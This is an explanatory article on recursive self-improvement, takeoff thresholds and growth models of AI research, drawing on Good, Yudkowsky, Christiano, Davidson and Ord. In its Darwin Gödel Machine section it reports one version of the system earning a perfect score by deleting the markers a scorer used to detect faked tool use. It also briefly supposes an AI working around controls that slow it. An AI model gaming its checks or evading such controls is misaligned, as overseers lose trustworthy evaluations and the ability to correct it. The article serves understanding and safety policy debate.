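# Recursive self-improvement thresholds and the risk of a premature takeoff

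## What recursive self-improvement is and why people expect a threshold

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with or without human help. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. It has always come with a suspicion that there is a level of machine ability past which the process would keep going without human effort, perhaps faster than anyone could follow.

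Plenty of ordinary software improves itself in a small way, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the word "recursive" for a system that gets better at improving itself. One of his examples that doesn't qualify is a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain. Adding memory to the machine doesn't count either, because it doesn't make the machine any better at finding improvements.

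The term has since been used more loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involved. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had applied it to AI that merely speeds up AI research. RSI has begun only in this broader sense. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained in Scientific American that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

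### How people build an AI model, and which steps AI can do

A model such as Claude is a neural network, which is a huge collection of numbers with rules for combining them. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program, rather than a person, sets the numbers. It feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers a little each time so that the network's predictions improve. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

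Research on that program runs in a cycle. It starts with an idea, such as that a model would learn faster if it saw easy text before hard text. Someone writes code to sort the text, and the team tests the idea, usually with a cheap experiment in which they train two small models, one on sorted text and one on unsorted, and compare them. If sorting helps, it goes into the full training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months while engineers keep the system running. The team then tests what the finished model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and the results suggest the next ideas to try.

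AI systems now do much of this work. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic. It also helps keep training running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computers, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting. In experiments with a fixed goal, such as making a small training program run as fast as possible, it outperforms skilled people. Anthropic has also given Claude-based agents nearly all of one research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People picked the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The resulting method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

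For now, the work left to people is mostly judging which problems are worth the effort, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. The size of this human share and how fast it is shrinking are empirical questions.

In this cycle, a model writes code and runs experiments that go into a different, later model rather than rewriting itself, so the "self" in self-improvement refers to a series of models, each helping to build the next. Yampolskiy noticed the same difficulty in theory, that it is hard to say what the self was if a system replaces nearly all of its own code from one generation to the next.

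### Good's argument

The classic argument for expecting this cycle to run away comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned roughly as follows.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
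2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". Writers who quote the passage often omit this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it.

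Steps 1 to 3 are coherent. Step 4 is weaker, because being able to outdo human designers doesn't imply being able to outdo yourself. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that even if humans can eventually build an AI that is their equal, and that AI can build another equal, it doesn't follow that either of them can improve without limit.

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the premise missing from Good's argument and named it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. If that is true, one AI that can build a slightly better AI is enough to start a series of continuing improvements. If it is false, the gains can shrink toward zero. Suppose the first redesign makes a system 10% better, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The last system ends up only about a fifth better than the first, however many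 generations follow. Good's argument therefore leaves open an empirical question about how much each gain in intelligence adds to the ability to design the next system, and most of the later literature is an attempt to answer it.

Step 1 also requires more than the argument needs. The argument depends only on skill at designing machines, so a system that was bad at poetry and politics would suffice if it were good enough at AI research. Good (1959) had first put it this way, writing in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an "explosion" would "clearly occur" once a machine was "good enough" to be put to work on designing a better one. That is already a claim about a threshold, though Good did not indicate where the threshold lies.

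Good was less sure in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he proposed teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, but he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. He guessed that this would all happen in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. These dates were badly wrong, which counts against Good as a forecaster but has little bearing on his argument, because it doesn't depend on a date.

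### Seed AI

Good's argument started from an ultraintelligent machine that already existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would happen during the development of such a machine. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) introduced the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

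Yudkowsky's main distinction is between weak and strong self-improvement. Any improving process has an improver and a stock of things that it improves. In human culture, the stock is knowledge, which has grown faster and faster because knowing more makes it easier to learn more. The improver, the human brain, has stayed about the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement and puts biological evolution in the same class. A strongly self-improving process also improves the improver. For example, a seed AI that found a better way to reason would use it to look for the next one.

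Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to contribute little at first, when the programmers would do nearly all the useful work. Then the AI would take over a significant part of the labour, though progress would still depend on human creativity. Later the AI and the programmers would make the same kinds of improvement, with the programmers still better at it. The threshold comes when progress can continue without programmers. By the time the AI has made every improvement it can find, those improvements have made it intelligent enough to find more. If they haven't, it stalls until humans help.

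The division of labour at Anthropic in 2026 looks a lot like the middle of that sequence, but the mechanism is different. Yudkowsky pictured a program that reads and edits its own source code. Today, neural networks write the code for their successors, even though a page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder. They can do this because they became good at the same engineering work that people do, without any special insight into their own weights.

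### The comparison with a chain reaction

The word "threshold" suits this subject because of an analogy with nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape. Alan Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles, the stacks of uranium and graphite that served as the first reactors. A neutron entering a pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if the pile is large enough. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea for each idea they are given, while a few produce a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" The mathematician John von Neumann similarly wrote of a "critical size" above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote of a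 "threshold" after which "the world will not be the same".

Whether a nuclear chain reaction dies out or grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. At k = 0.99, a single neutron starts a chain that ends after about a hundred neutrons. At k = 1.01, the number of neutrons keeps growing until something else stops it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts the first human-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium. The team held it back with rods that absorb neutrons and drew one of them out in steps. After each step, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every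 two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

The value of k that afternoon was 1.0006. The growth was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, by the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI, Yudkowsky's counterpart to k is the return on an improvement that the system reinvests in making further improvements. He calls the result a fizzle if the return is below one, combustion if it is slightly above one, and an explosion if it is far above one and comes quickly. Combustion is something like the steady compound growth of the world economy.

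Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not arguing by analogy, and he is right to be careful. The pile proves that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in the outcome. He and Nate Soares make the same point in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they note that the neutrons above the threshold are no different from those below it. The pile does not show whether any AI has a k above one. The analogy also fails in that uranium does not push the control rods back out, whereas an AI with goals of its own might work around whatever was slowing it down.

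### Takeoff, and three claims about it

In current usage, an intelligence explosion is RSI strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "hard" takeoff takes days or months, and a "soft" one takes years or longer. The terms overlap but aren't equivalent, because RSI with poor returns produces no explosion, and a slow takeoff could happen with people doing much of the research throughout.

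Worries about an early takeoff bundle together three claims that need separate testing.

One assumption is that a threshold exists and that someone could identify it. Fermi could predict which layer of uranium would make his reactor sustain a chain reaction because he had a theory of how neutrons behave. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who think AI will probably cross such thresholds, say that no one knows how far away they are.

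AI could also cross the threshold before anyone understands what follows, which would make the takeoff premature. The AI doing the improving might lack this understanding, as might the people running it. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. I. J. Good, writing about machines that ultraintelligent machines would design, asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

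The last is that a system simpler than a human mind could be enough. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that an AI need not match people in general before it begins to improve on its programmers' work. Pathogens may be a parallel. A virus with a few genes and no brain can kill an animal that has billions of neurons. Whether the parallel holds for AI, including systems that might copy themselves and evolve, depends on what makes pathogens so effective.

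In December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, but people still chose the problems and judged the results. No system had yet built its successor without human help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in May that he thought this was more likely than not to happen by the end of 2028.

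## Four things "threshold" can mean

People use "threshold" to mean four things: a change in who does the work of building AI, as in Jack Clark's forecast for 2028; the point at which a process keeps itself going, as in Fermi's pile; a sudden leap in ability; and a line that a company or government writes into its rules. Evidence that AI has reached one of these is not evidence that it has reached the others, but arguments about an early takeoff often shift from one meaning to another.

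Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from 28 publications, starting with Good's in 1965, and found that most of the terms never caught on beyond the people who coined them, so the wider vocabulary doesn't clear up the ambiguity.

### The definitions

AI crosses the automation threshold when it can do all the research and engineering needed to build its successor, without people. This doesn't normally include making chips or running power stations. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, for instance, require only systems that could replace any remote worker on an AI company's research staff.

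Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can barely keep a field going without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", the work would speed up if the people left. The automation threshold requires only adequacy, so a lab whose AI needed twenty years to produce a better successor alone would already have crossed it. Davidson and Tom Houlden use a much higher standard. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 researchers' worth of thinking for each person replaced. Two people who agree that AI will "automate AI research" by 2028 could therefore differ by a factor of hundreds on how much research it will then do.

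AI is past the feedback threshold if, with the number of human researchers and the stock of chips held fixed, each improvement makes the next improvement of the same size come sooner. In the simplest models, this means that returns to research, r, are above 1. It doesn't matter who does the research, so the existing staff can carry on working. But if a lab hired more researchers or bought more chips, the speed-up might come from the extra money.

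A capability jump is a sudden large rise in ability from a small change in design or scale. It can happen to a system that has never done any AI research. Whether a rise counts as sudden depends on what you measure. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The result shocked people, even though researchers could afterwards plot steady improvement in the underlying methods.

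A policy threshold is a level of ability at which a company or government has decided to apply safeguards. Because people choose it, they can put it in the wrong place or tie it to something other than ability. In 2024 an international group of AI scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a red line against any AI system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Under that wording, whether a program crosses the line depends on whether it has permission, as well as on what it does.

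### Crossing one without another

Suppose AI does all the research at a company, and each doubling of its software's efficiency takes longer than the last: six months, then nine, then fourteen. This company has passed the automation threshold but not the feedback threshold. A second company keeps the same 500 researchers and chips, and its people still choose every experiment, but its doublings take twelve months, then ten, then eight. It has passed the feedback threshold without passing the automation threshold.

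Clark similarly distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which the labs' productivity rises and the gains compound. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek warned in 2023 that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself.

The other pairs come apart just as easily.

| Pair | A case of one without the other |
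|---|---|
| Automation threshold, capability jump | AI takes over a lab's tasks one at a time over ten years, until none is left for people. Its abilities never jump. |
| Feedback threshold, capability jump | Humans became far more capable than other apes, though none of their ancestors ever redesigned a brain. |
| Automation threshold, policy threshold | A company's safeguards apply once AI can do a junior researcher's job. It still can't do without its senior researchers. |
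| Feedback threshold, policy threshold | A lab's progress accelerates, but its rules cover only research with no human involved, so they trigger nothing. |
| Capability jump, policy threshold | A new model is suddenly excellent at something that nobody thought to put in the rules. |

### Three hard cases

The leading labs in 2026 are close to having AI write nearly all the code while people choose the experiments. Herb Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who described the training of new experimental models there as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. However much code AI writes, such a lab is below the automation threshold as long as its research would stop if the people left.

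The share of code doesn't show whether the lab is past the feedback threshold. The lab's speed is a better clue. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic had made about two years' progress at the earlier pace in one year, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Even an exact doubling wouldn't show that the lab is past the threshold, because the time per generation would have to keep falling with the same people and chips. If AI help cuts that time from twelve months to six, and the next generation also takes six, the lab is faster but has stopped accelerating.

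The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify because it rewrites itself. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built it in 2025, starting from a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets it do things such as view and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions and uses its failures on programming problems to choose a change, which the agent then makes to its own program. If the new version still works, it joins the archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start.

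The process was partly recursive. Progress levelled off sooner when the researchers made the original agent do all the editing instead of letting improved agents do it. But the language model inside the agent never changed. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, says that agents that improve their own prompts, tools, memory and code are improving their workflow, while true RSI would improve how people build models, including the data, architecture and training methods. By that standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine is well short of the automation threshold. Its scores rose over 80 rounds, but that doesn't show that it passed the feedback threshold, which would require the gains to accelerate.

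People also set the tests. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese explainer on RSI, compares this to an exam in which the candidate can change neither the exam room nor the examiner. Keeping the tests under human control makes sense because a system may cheat on them. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from pretending to have used tools they hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect this.

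A later system, AIDE², ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it hadn't seen. But Huxiu finds no public evidence that the improved system was better at making the next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine comparison hints that an improved system can be better at this, though only for one kind of task.

The remaining hard case is a model that designs a different model without changing itself, as today's models do. Vincent Conitzer counts this as RSI in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), but others want a narrower term. In the online discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, one participant distinguishes "easy" RSI, in which model A trains model B from scratch, from "hard" RSI, in which a model's architecture changes while its memories and goals stay the same. Another replies that the two are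 more of a continuum.

Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves "true RSI" for a system that can see how it works and edit itself directly. If such a system found that its working memory was too small for research, it could enlarge it. An AI researcher might diagnose the same problem in a neural network and have no idea how to fix it.

This distinction doesn't move the automation or feedback threshold, because both depend on whether a better system arrives and how soon. It does affect speed, since a direct edit might take minutes, while training a new model takes weeks or months. Lermen also thinks the indirect route is more likely to go wrong, for example if new models learn to cheat on training tasks that their less capable predecessors designed.

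### What the "self" is

Salvaggio objects to the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and asks what the "self" is. AI agents are many copies of one trained model, and what the system can do depends on where you draw its boundary. Citing a technical paper, Salvaggio adds that any self-improvement loop relies on a measurable signal to stand in for a person's judgement. Automatic tests provide a good signal for code, but there is no equally good signal for whether a research question is worth asking, so success at coding doesn't necessarily carry over to the rest of AI research.

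This complaint about the phrase is fair, and it also affects the feedback threshold, because whether a system improves itself depends on where we draw its boundary. Almost nothing today improves itself if the boundary goes around a single model, but if it goes around the whole economy, self-improvement began centuries ago. Any sensible boundary is somewhere in between, and whatever falls outside it counts as outside help.

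One easily overlooked source of that help is expert-made training tasks. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to design practice tasks for AI models. A task might be a cross-border company buyout, with documents, a spreadsheet and criteria for success, and labs buy these tasks by the thousand. A lab that buys more of them every year could speed up its progress without any feedback from its own AI. Anyone who claims that AI has crossed the feedback threshold therefore needs to say what they are holding fixed, including researchers, chips and expert-made training tasks.

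Salvaggio also expects a closed loop to degenerate, like the sound from a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This is a prediction of poor returns, and whether it is right does not depend on how one defines the self.

### Whether there is a sharp line

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes two arguments Yudkowsky has offered for sharp thresholds. His argument from feedback, made in 2008, is that a system whose improvements help it improve further should either peter out or take off. Gradual improvement would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which would be a coincidence. His argument from human evolution is about capability jumps and doesn't depend on feedback.

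Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The human brain is three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring, but it has no special module for engineering. It also grew gradually as humans evolved. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees haven't made even a tenth of the progress needed to get there. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *If Anyone Builds It* that brains crossed at least one threshold as they evolved into human ones, and that AI could cross one too. They don't know what made the difference for humans. It may have been language, or abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once.

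Size alone looks like a poor candidate for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and give an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That is a 1,200-fold increase, equivalent to repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human five or six times. The models became much more useful, but it is hard to identify one such increase that opened a gap comparable to the one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the human thresholds may not apply to AI, which had some knowledge of language and science from the start.

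Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has become the leading defender of the gradual view, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He thinks the comparison with apes is weak because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to do science, and abilities that aren't selected for can change abruptly. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't explain the main fact, that a few genetic changes to an ape opened up physics, medicine and engineering all at once. If evolution could stumble on changes like that, AI developers might too.

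Yudkowsky is probably right that such changes exist, but the main question is whether people would fail to find them, as a comment in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out. Thousands of researchers are looking for cheap ways to make AI better, and they will probably find weak versions of a powerful idea before the strong one. A jump is more likely where they aren't looking, for example if a deeper kind of intelligence has little commercial value until it is nearly complete.

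Christiano has also argued that nothing special happens at the feedback threshold. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (Soares and Bensinger, 2022) defended their institute's old emphasis on RSI as a reply to people who thought AI could never far exceed humans. Soares and Bensinger conceded that AI might become dangerous before it did much self-improvement. Christiano answered in the comments that improving AI is just one of the many things people do, and that AI should get good at it at about the same time as other things. His rough guess was that AI would surpass people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research. Research would accelerate over years while people still contributed to it. On this view, k rises above one well before takeoff, possibly without anyone noticing.

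A competent programmer in the 1970s could have written a program that makes random changes to programs, including itself, and keeps the changes that improve their scores. A weak system can have a k above one if it has long enough to find each improvement, so we learn little from the value of k unless we also know how long a round takes.

Soares partly conceded, guessing that he and Yudkowsky had conflated the threshold for RSI with other critical thresholds. He now thought the important threshold was whichever came first, the one for self-improvement or the one that humans had crossed and chimpanzees hadn't. He added that self-improvement would be easier to start in a clean, well-understood design than in a huge opaque model. By this point neither Soares nor Christiano treated the feedback threshold as decisive. Christiano expected AI to approach it gradually, and Soares thought a capability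 jump might come before it.

Events since 2022 favour Christiano's view of how AI would enter AI research. He expected it to program and run experiments much as people do, under heavy human oversight, and so far it has. The easier work has also come first. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic figures showing that Claude could solve 65% of routine coding problems in September 2025, but less than 20% of open-ended ones. By May 2026 it could solve 90% of the routine problems and 76% of the open-ended ones. That is very fast, but it looks more like continuous progress than a sudden jump.

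Christiano also made a prediction that people can now check. He expected that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and more likely about a trillion. If METR is right about Anthropic, at least one company has already reached that doubling.

A gradual approach doesn't guarantee much warning, though. Yudkowsky agrees that a nearly critical pile preceded the first critical one, but only by an hour. Christiano himself gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year before it has completed a doubling in four.

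### Drawing a line anyway

If AI gets better at AI research gradually, anyone who wants a rule has to choose the point at which it applies. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has launched an initiative on recursive self-improvement (RSI) with a grant of $875,000, because there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first piece in the institute's series, Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

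"Configurations" is a good word for it, since the same model can be harmless in one arrangement and worrying in another. A coding agent that edits its own tools while people control the tests would be in a different configuration if it also controlled its tests, training data and computing budget, though its initial ability would be the same. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is less precise when it describes its subject as systems that can modify their own behaviour, because that description also covers an assistant that saves notes for the next conversation.

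Huxiu recommends keeping the tests and permissions outside the control of the system that is improving. An inspector could check this by finding out whether the AI can change its own tests, without needing a theory of intelligence or an estimate of k.

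## When improvement sustains itself

Economists have a simple model of how research effort turns into better technology, and it gives an exact condition for the feedback threshold. As AI improves, it can do more research, but the remaining improvements also get harder to find. AI crosses the threshold when the first effect outpaces the second.

Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made its software efficient enough for the same chips to run two such AIs. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even as the number of AIs grows.

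Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. The doublings then take two months, one and a half, and just over one. If this pattern continues, the number of AIs becomes infinite after eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### The growth equation

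Economists usually model research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it like this:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computation. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

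The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice, some researchers have the same idea or get in one another's way, so λ is usually lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by only about 1.5.

The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers can improve it at about 71% of the previous percentage rate.

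If people do all the research and their number stays the same, growth slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, a lab has to keep hiring so that E^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort then produces λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is r, the returns to research. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is computing power times efficiency: E = c × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

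growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything except the last factor is now constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. The feedback threshold is therefore r = λ/β = 1.

Good's argument that machines designing better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion therefore works only if r is above 1. Even an r above 1 may not be enough if research needs experiments as well as thinking, because the equation leaves experiments out.

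The meaning of r varies between papers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the equation for A's absolute growth. This exponent and λ/β both have their threshold at 1, but their values generally differ elsewhere. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, λ/β is 3 and Ord's exponent is 1.4.

The condition also applies to research that people and AI do together. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much the amount of improvement made each month rises when efficiency rises by 1%, counting every way efficiency affects later research. If the monthly amount rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates without outside help.

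With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, a 1% gain in efficiency raises monthly improvement by 0.5% if research effort stays the same. If AI does all the research, the extra AI labour adds 0.6%, for a total of 1.1%. But if people still do so much of the work that total effort rises by only 0.5%, the extra labour adds 0.3%, and the total of 0.8% is below the 1% threshold. Partial automation can be enough, but at r = 1.2 effort has to rise by at least 0.83% for each 1% gain in efficiency.

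### Two companies on either side of the threshold

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that AI software has recently been doubling every three months and use a central value of 0.6 for λ. Suppose two companies have automated all their research and start from these figures, but β is 0.5 at one and 0.7 at the other.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. That is about 0.93 times as long for the first company and 1.07 times as long for the second.

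| Doubling | Months it takes if β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | Months it takes if β = 0.7 (r ≈ 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2nd | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 5th | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 10th | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 20th | 0.8 | 11.2 |

If each doubling takes the same fraction of the time the previous one took, the total time for all the doublings is finite. For the company with β = 0.5, that total is 3 / (1 − 0.933), or about 45 months, by which time efficiency goes to infinity in the equation. The other company's efficiency never goes to infinity, and its first 20 doublings take more than ten years.

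Early on, though, the companies look almost the same. Their second doublings differ by less than two weeks, and after six months one company's software is only about 10% more efficient than the other's. Nobody can measure software progress that precisely. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. A company could therefore pass the feedback threshold and be unable to tell for a year or more.

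The timing also depends on how fast research is going when AI takes it over. Davidson and Houlden guess that replacing each researcher with 30 fast AI copies would speed up software progress about eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. An eightfold speed-up would shorten the first doubling from three months to 11 days, and the 45 months to less than six.

Even self-improvement that slows down over time could be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. They think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today from all sources together, but it would happen when AI could already do its developers' jobs.

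### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the example with β = 0.5, the graph of efficiency against time has a vertical asymptote at 45 months, meaning that efficiency grows without limit as that date approaches. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite efficiency, and treats an asymptote as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. He asks whether accelerating growth must lead to an asymptote at all.

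There is a simple test. Suppose that efficiency grows at a rate f(A), which depends only on its current level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA / f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by your speed. Adding up all these times gives:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If this integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1 divided by the starting level, which is finite. For f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, the integral is infinite.

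In the Jones equation, f(A) is always a power of A, and under that restriction any faster-than-exponential growth has a vertical asymptote. Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A × log A. Its growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach a given A is the integral of 1 / (A log A), which is log(log A), and this rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Efficiency therefore grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date.

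In the A log A case, the doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and these fractions add up to infinity. In the company with β = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, so the total time is finite.

Growth of this kind might occur if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, since a small amount of duplicated effort would prevent it. The case would have little importance if AI really improved continuously.

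### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. A real lab must build a new system before using it, and the time this takes is the generation time. Ord argues that the generation time largely determines how explosive the process can be.

Suppose that generation time never falls below one month. At most 12 generations fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency at the end of the year is finite too. This is true no matter how large each improvement is. Ord proves that an asymptote has two requirements:

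1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a limited period.
2. Efficiency must grow beyond every finite level as the generations go by.

Exceeding one requirement by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twice the length of the first, and adding the same small amount to A each time is enough to produce an asymptote. If generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, there is no asymptote even when each generation multiplies A by 2^A.

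An older example of the first case is a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AIs would then work twice as fast and produce the next doubling in one year, the one after in half a year, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Ord notes that real chip progress has needed more and more labour and money, and that new factories and physical limits would be obstacles.

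Generation time also changes the worked example. In this version, β is still 0.5, but each system takes three months to build, and the size of each improvement depends on efficiency at the start of those three months. The first generation still doubles efficiency. After 45 months, when the continuous equation reaches infinity, 15 generations have passed and efficiency is about ten million times its starting level.

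Doubling time can fall while generation time stays the same, so one can't substitute for the other. If a lab takes three months to build each system, and successive generations improve efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold, the average doubling time within each generation falls from three months to about three weeks.

Long training runs could limit how far generation time falls. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that the largest runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that a lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more capable system. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, any number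 of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75% as long.

But gains that a lab uses to speed up its runs can't also be used to make the system more capable. An explosion by this route requires the lab to keep shortening its runs while keeping r above 1. Eth and Davidson don't expect this to go on forever, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can already rewrite its own tools in seconds or minutes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did, but it will probably run out of improvements if the underlying language model stays the same.

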